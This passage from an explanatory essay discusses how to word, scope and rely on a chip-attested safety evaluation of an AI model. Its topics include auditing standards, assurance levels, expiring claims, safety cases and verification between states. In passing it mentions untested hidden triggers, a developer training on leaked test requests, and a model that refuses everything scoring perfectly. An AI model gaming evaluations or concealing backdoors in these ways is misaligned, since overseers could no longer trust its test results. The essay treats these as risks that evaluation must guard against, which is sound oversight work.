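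A neutral host would have reassured outsiders more than any item on the list, but Google would have had to send its weights to another company's data centre. Keeping the weights in its own cloud was safer for Google, but it is also why outsiders have to trust Google so much. An independent witness at Google's data centre might be an acceptable compromise if the witness could confirm which machine ran the test and that nobody tampered with it.

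Google and AVERI could still publish the settings, the number of prompts and any attestation reports they kept. But if the enclave didn't hash the weights and prompts during the run, publishing those hashes now would show only which files the two organisations say they used. The enclave no longer exists, so they would then have to repeat the evaluation to get a chip-signed link between the files and the answers.

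## Wording the result and deciding what to rest on it

Even if A and B publish a full record and it passes every check, few people will read it. Most will see one sentence about it in a press release, sales brochure or news story, and will judge the result by that.

### An overstated sentence and an accurate one

A's marketing staff might write:

> A's new model: independently proven safe.

"Independently" is doubtful because B is a competitor and tested the model by arrangement with A. "Proven" is wrong because the chip's signature shows only that a program counted 10 failures, which proves nothing about other requests. "Safe" would cover cyberattacks, bad medical advice and many other risks that B's requests may not have tested. The sentence also doesn't identify the model, so A could keep using the same wording for the next version.

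An accurate statement is longer:

> On 3 November 2026, A and B ran the model "A-3" (weights hash 7c1e…) on 500 requests that B describes as hazardous (suite hash e09b…). Both companies had reviewed the evaluation code (code hash 52fa…). The test ran in an AMD enclave with one NVIDIA GPU, on a machine owned by a cloud company with no stake in A or B. By B's marking rules, which count only complete answers, the model complied with 10 of the 500 requests (2.0%). Nobody outside B has reviewed the requests. A and B did not examine other kinds of harm, long conversations, hidden triggers or the service that A's customers use. Neither company offers an opinion on whether the model is safe.

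| Phrase | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "On 3 November 2026" | Readers need the date to tell whether a later update or hardware flaw matters. It should come from a public log, because AMD's report is undated. |
| "the model 'A-3' (weights hash 7c1e…)" | A chose the name and could reuse it. The hash fits only one set of files. |
| "that B describes as hazardous" | A signed without seeing the requests, so this description is B's alone. |
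| "evaluation code that both had reviewed" | Two reviews make a bug less likely. If either company hid part of its code, the statement should give the names of those who read that part. |
| "an AMD enclave with one NVIDIA GPU" | Readers can look up whether a newly discovered flaw affects this hardware. |
| "a cloud company with no stake in either" | Someone with physical access to the machine might be able to forge the report. |
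| "By B's marking rules" | A stricter rule might have given a higher count. |
| "10 of the 500 requests (2.0%)" | A percentage alone would hide the size of the test. |
| "Nobody outside B has reviewed the requests" | The quality of the suite is the largest unknown in the result. |
| "did not examine" | Readers may otherwise assume that the test covered whatever worries them. |
| "Neither company offers an opinion" | Readers have to reach their own conclusion about safety. |

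A journalist with room for one sentence could write, "A's model gave complete answers to 10 of 500 requests that its competitor B calls hazardous, but nobody outside B has checked the requests." A confidence interval belongs in the longer statement only if B drew the requests at random from a pool it describes.

### Findings and opinions in accounting

Accountants also have to separate what they found from what they think it means. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has a different standard for reporting each.

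IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) covers agreed-upon procedures, in which the client and the accountant settle on a list of checks and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings. In the standard's sample letter, the accountant lists every contract worth over $25,000 and checks whether at least three approved contractors bid for each one. The accountant gives no opinion on whether the client buys goods honestly or well, so readers have to judge that for themselves.

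IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013) distinguishes two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the practitioner collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states an opinion. For "limited assurance", the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and states only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement.

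The record from A and B is much closer to a report on agreed-upon procedures. The companies agreed on a procedure, the enclave carried it out, and the record gives the count. The IAASB defines findings as factual results that different practitioners should be able to reproduce, and a second run would probably give a count close to 10. The record could also use the disclaimers from such a report, in which the accountant must state that the report may not suit other purposes, that further procedures might have brought other matters to light, and that the accountant does not vouch for the choice of procedures.

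The record falls short of even this standard in some respects. An accountant must be objective (though the international ethics code does not require independence for this work) and must refuse the job if the procedures appear unsuitable, for instance because somebody chose them to bias readers. Nobody in A and B's arrangement has that duty. The accountant must also describe the procedures clearly enough for readers to understand them, which is difficult when the requests are secret. But the chip's signature lets outsiders check that the agreed program ran, whereas readers of an accountant's report have to trust that the accountant did the work.

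According to the standard's guidance for accountants, "we certify" and "we verify" may sound like an opinion. A and B should avoid both phrases and be careful with "attested". Engineers call a result attested when a chip has signed it, but auditors use "attestation engagement" for a type of assurance work, so a banker who reads "attested failure rate" may think that an audit firm vouches for the number.

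### What an evaluator must add to give an opinion

An evaluator who wanted to give an opinion on A's model under the assurance standard would need several things that the record lacks.

1. A claim that evidence can settle, with criteria that readers can see. IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Safe" does not meet that test. "A's public app gives complete answers to fewer than 5% of requests in ten published categories" might.
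2. Independence and competence. B competes with A, so somebody else would have to give the opinion, and that person would need to understand both toxins and software testing.
3. Enough good evidence. The evaluator would have to read B's requests, re-mark a sample of the answers, inspect any hidden code, find out how many runs there were and test the app itself.
4. A written conclusion that makes its level of assurance clear. If the evidence is too thin even for a qualified conclusion, the evaluator must decline to give one or withdraw.

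*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal led by AVERI's founder Miles Brundage, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. The durations and forms of access below come from a summary, *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks, with limited non-public information | Findings mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice |
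| AAL-2 | Months, with more internal information and staff interviews | Findings about negligence, broken policies and cherry-picked results | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Years, with nearly all internal information | Findings about the whole company that take less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous over years, with full access | Ruling out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

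The signed record alone does not reach any of these levels, because nobody has audited A. It does establish one narrow fact without relying on A's word: which program produced the count. An AAL-1 auditor could use the record as one piece of evidence, but would still depend on A for most of the rest.

### Evidence from the browser padlock

A and B might want to replace their long statement with a badge. From the 1990s, web browsers displayed a similar badge, a padlock, when a site used HTTPS. HTTPS stops third parties from reading or altering data between the user and the site, but the padlock never meant that the site was honest.

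In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States what the browser's padlock icon meant.

| What people thought the padlock meant | Share |
|---|---|
| A secure connection and nothing more (correct) | 11% |
| A secure connection and other protections as well | 59% |
| Only other protections, such as protection from phishing | 30% |

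The respondents also looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Among those who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Of all respondents, 74% would probably have gone on with an order when the picture included the padlock, compared with 50% when it didn't.

The researchers acknowledge that these numbers may not carry over to real shopping, because a survey prompts people to think about security. But Google found the misunderstanding serious enough to act on. It had redesigned the icon in 2016, but that didn't fix the problem. Google then announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) that Chrome would switch to a neutral settings symbol that September. According to the post, nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS, so they had the padlock too.

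In their report on the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues hope that software will one day check all the hashes and keys with almost no human effort, and they describe the eventual goal as an equivalent of the "HTTPS lock icon". They are right to want this, because hardly any customer will compare a measurement with a reference value by hand. But an icon for a passed check would probably mislead people more than the padlock did, because "tested in an enclave" is harder to understand than "secure connection" and easy to misread as "safe AI".

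HTTPS succeeded even though people didn't understand the icon. In 2013, 14% of the million most popular sites supported it, and by 2023 it protected over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows. Chrome still warns users about sites without it. A's app could likewise warn users if the weights on the server no longer match the tested hash or the statement has lapsed, and show no badge otherwise.

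Accurate wording does not fully solve the problem either. Only 17% of the respondents who noticed that the padlock was missing from the picture would have continued with the order, but 78% would have after seeing a panel explaining that the connection was secure. The panel was correct, but it gave no information about whether the shop was honest. A and B should therefore print what they did not examine right beside the 2.0%, so that readers see both together.

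### When the statement lapses

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding list its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one fails. For A and B, some events make the old count doubtful, while others only make it irrelevant to the current product.

| Event | Effect on the 2.0% result |
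|---|---|
| A changes the weights | The count still holds for the old weights but does not describe the new ones. |
| AMD or NVIDIA revokes a certificate or withdraws trust in the firmware | The count itself is in doubt, unless a public log shows that the record is older than the attack. |
| B's requests leak | The count stands if the leak came after the run. If nobody knows when the leak happened, A may have trained on the requests. |
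| B retires the suite and publishes it | Outsiders can judge the old count better, but a later model's score on these requests means little. |
| Somebody finds a bug in the marking code | The count may be wrong, and B should re-mark the answers if the companies kept them. |

A statement that lapses only when something happens depends on somebody to report it, and A has little reason to announce that its good result is out of date. A fixed expiry date leaves it to the companies to renew the test. They could add this to the statement:

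> This statement applies only to the weights with the hash above. It lapses on 3 May 2027, or earlier if A replaces those weights in its products, if AMD or NVIDIA withdraws trust in the hardware or firmware, or if B retires the requests or learns that they have leaked. A and B will announce any early lapse on the page where they published the record.

Six months is an arbitrary period, and a company that updates its model every month will need a new test long before then. After the result lapses, people can still cite it in the past tense, as something A-3 did in November 2026.

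### Buying a model

A buyer can usually change supplier, so a modest amount of evidence may be enough. The record is nearly irrelevant to a hospital that wants summaries of patient notes, because B did not test accuracy. It is more useful to a company that plans to offer a public chatbot, especially if B has run the same suite on competing models. Matching suite hashes would confirm that the comparison is fair.

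The buyer should also find out how often the model refuses legitimate requests. B's suite contains only requests a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A school could have its chemistry teachers write 200 ordinary questions about acids and poisons and see how many the model answers. The buyer's staff can run a test like this in a day or two, with the instructions and filters they plan to use.

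Other evidence has to come from A. The contract can require A to serve the weights with the tested hash, to give notice before changing them, and to let the buyer leave if it does. If A serves the model from an enclave, the buyer's own software can check the hash.

Public agencies may have to require more than the signed record. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing laws on procurement and performance measurement already give agencies the authority to keep evaluating an AI system after they buy it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. An agency could accept the signed record in a first round of bids and require an AAL-1 audit from the winner.

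### Permitting a release

A regulator who lets A release its model takes a larger risk than a buyer does, particularly if people can download the weights, because A cannot then recall the copies. A bad result is more useful here than a good one. If A's model had complied with 200 of the 500 requests, the regulator could reasonably refuse permission based on the record alone.

A good result needs careful reading, since 2.0% is a rate per request and a determined person can try many times. If each new wording had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

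1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

Real attempts are not independent. The model may refuse every version of one request and grant every version of another. Retrying then helps less than it would if attempts were independent, but the regulator cannot tell from the record how much less.

Industries such as nuclear power and aerospace handle this kind of decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. For A's model, the top claim might be that releasing it will not give substantial help to people who want to make toxins, and the record would support only part of the argument for that claim.

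| Part of the argument | Evidence | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely answers direct hazardous requests | The signed record and an expert review of B's requests | A, B and chemists appointed by the regulator |
| Skilled users cannot easily get round the refusals | Attacks by experts who adapt to the model | A government institute or a specialist testing company |
| The answers that get through give little practical help | Trials that compare people with and without the model | Independent researchers |
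| A would notice misuse and stop it | Inspection of A's monitoring, and interviews with staff | An auditor, or an evaluator working inside A |
| A will release the tested version | Checks of the hash, instructions and filters | A and the regulator |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence for such arguments into seven families, including empirical tests, expert judgement, formal methods and data from real use. The 2.0% is evidence from an empirical test.

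Evidence supports a claim only when somebody explains the connection. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise an AI safety case that attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A would make the same mistake if it put the record under the heading "our model is safe". It would have to argue that B's requests resemble those of real attackers, which the regulator could then dispute. Feakins and colleagues also object to AI safety cases that rely mainly on tests just before release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test planes didn't crash. A regulator who accepts this should also ask what A did during training to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

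The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, though they concede that a badly done one becomes a bureaucratic exercise. A practical safeguard for the regulator is to have someone outside A look for the weakest step in the argument.

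Some of the evidence has to come from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while the developer's staff are using the model. It recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo is moving into this work and stands to gain from the advice, but the argument applies directly to B, which saw only the answers of one finished model.

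The regulator also needs evaluators whom A did not choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund them. A should know the standard in advance. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the US government uses a framework that almost nobody outside it has seen to judge which frontier models can be released. If the standard is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether 2.0% is a pass.

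Even a well-founded finding may have no effect. The Belfer Center traced what policymakers did with 211 worrying findings from outside evaluations. It found documented responses to 40 of them, and only one response involved binding action. A regulator should therefore decide before the test what will follow from a bad result.

### Judging compliance with an agreement between states

Suppose A and B are in rival states that have agreed to limit the help AI models can give with weapons. The record gives both governments, and any third state, a failure rate for one set of weights, and neither side can quietly revise that figure. If the rate is high, the record is strong evidence of a problem, because A signed a result that hurts its own side.

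A low rate is much weaker evidence of compliance. It concerns one model that A's state chose to present, and both states may want outsiders to believe that the agreement is working. To conclude that a state is complying, other governments would have to rule out deliberate deception, which auditors could do only at AAL-4. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying model properties, computing workloads and audits among the field's unsolved problems.

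The missing evidence would have to come from several sources. A joint inspectorate could check the weights on randomly chosen servers and compare chip makers' sales records with the chips it finds in data centres. Intelligence agencies might find sites that a state did not declare, though they may be unwilling to show other governments how they know. A third state could also sign the result and write some of the test requests.

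The wording of the agreement affects how much signed records can show about compliance. If the agreement bans both states from possessing a model that helps design weapons, no number of signed records can show compliance, because either state could keep such a model on an undeclared server. If it instead requires each state to submit every model on public sale to a joint test every three months, inspectors can compare the list of products with the list of records to find missing tests. A state could meet that requirement and still hide a military model, so the agreement could make a missing or failed record grounds for an inspection, but should not let a good record replace an inspection.
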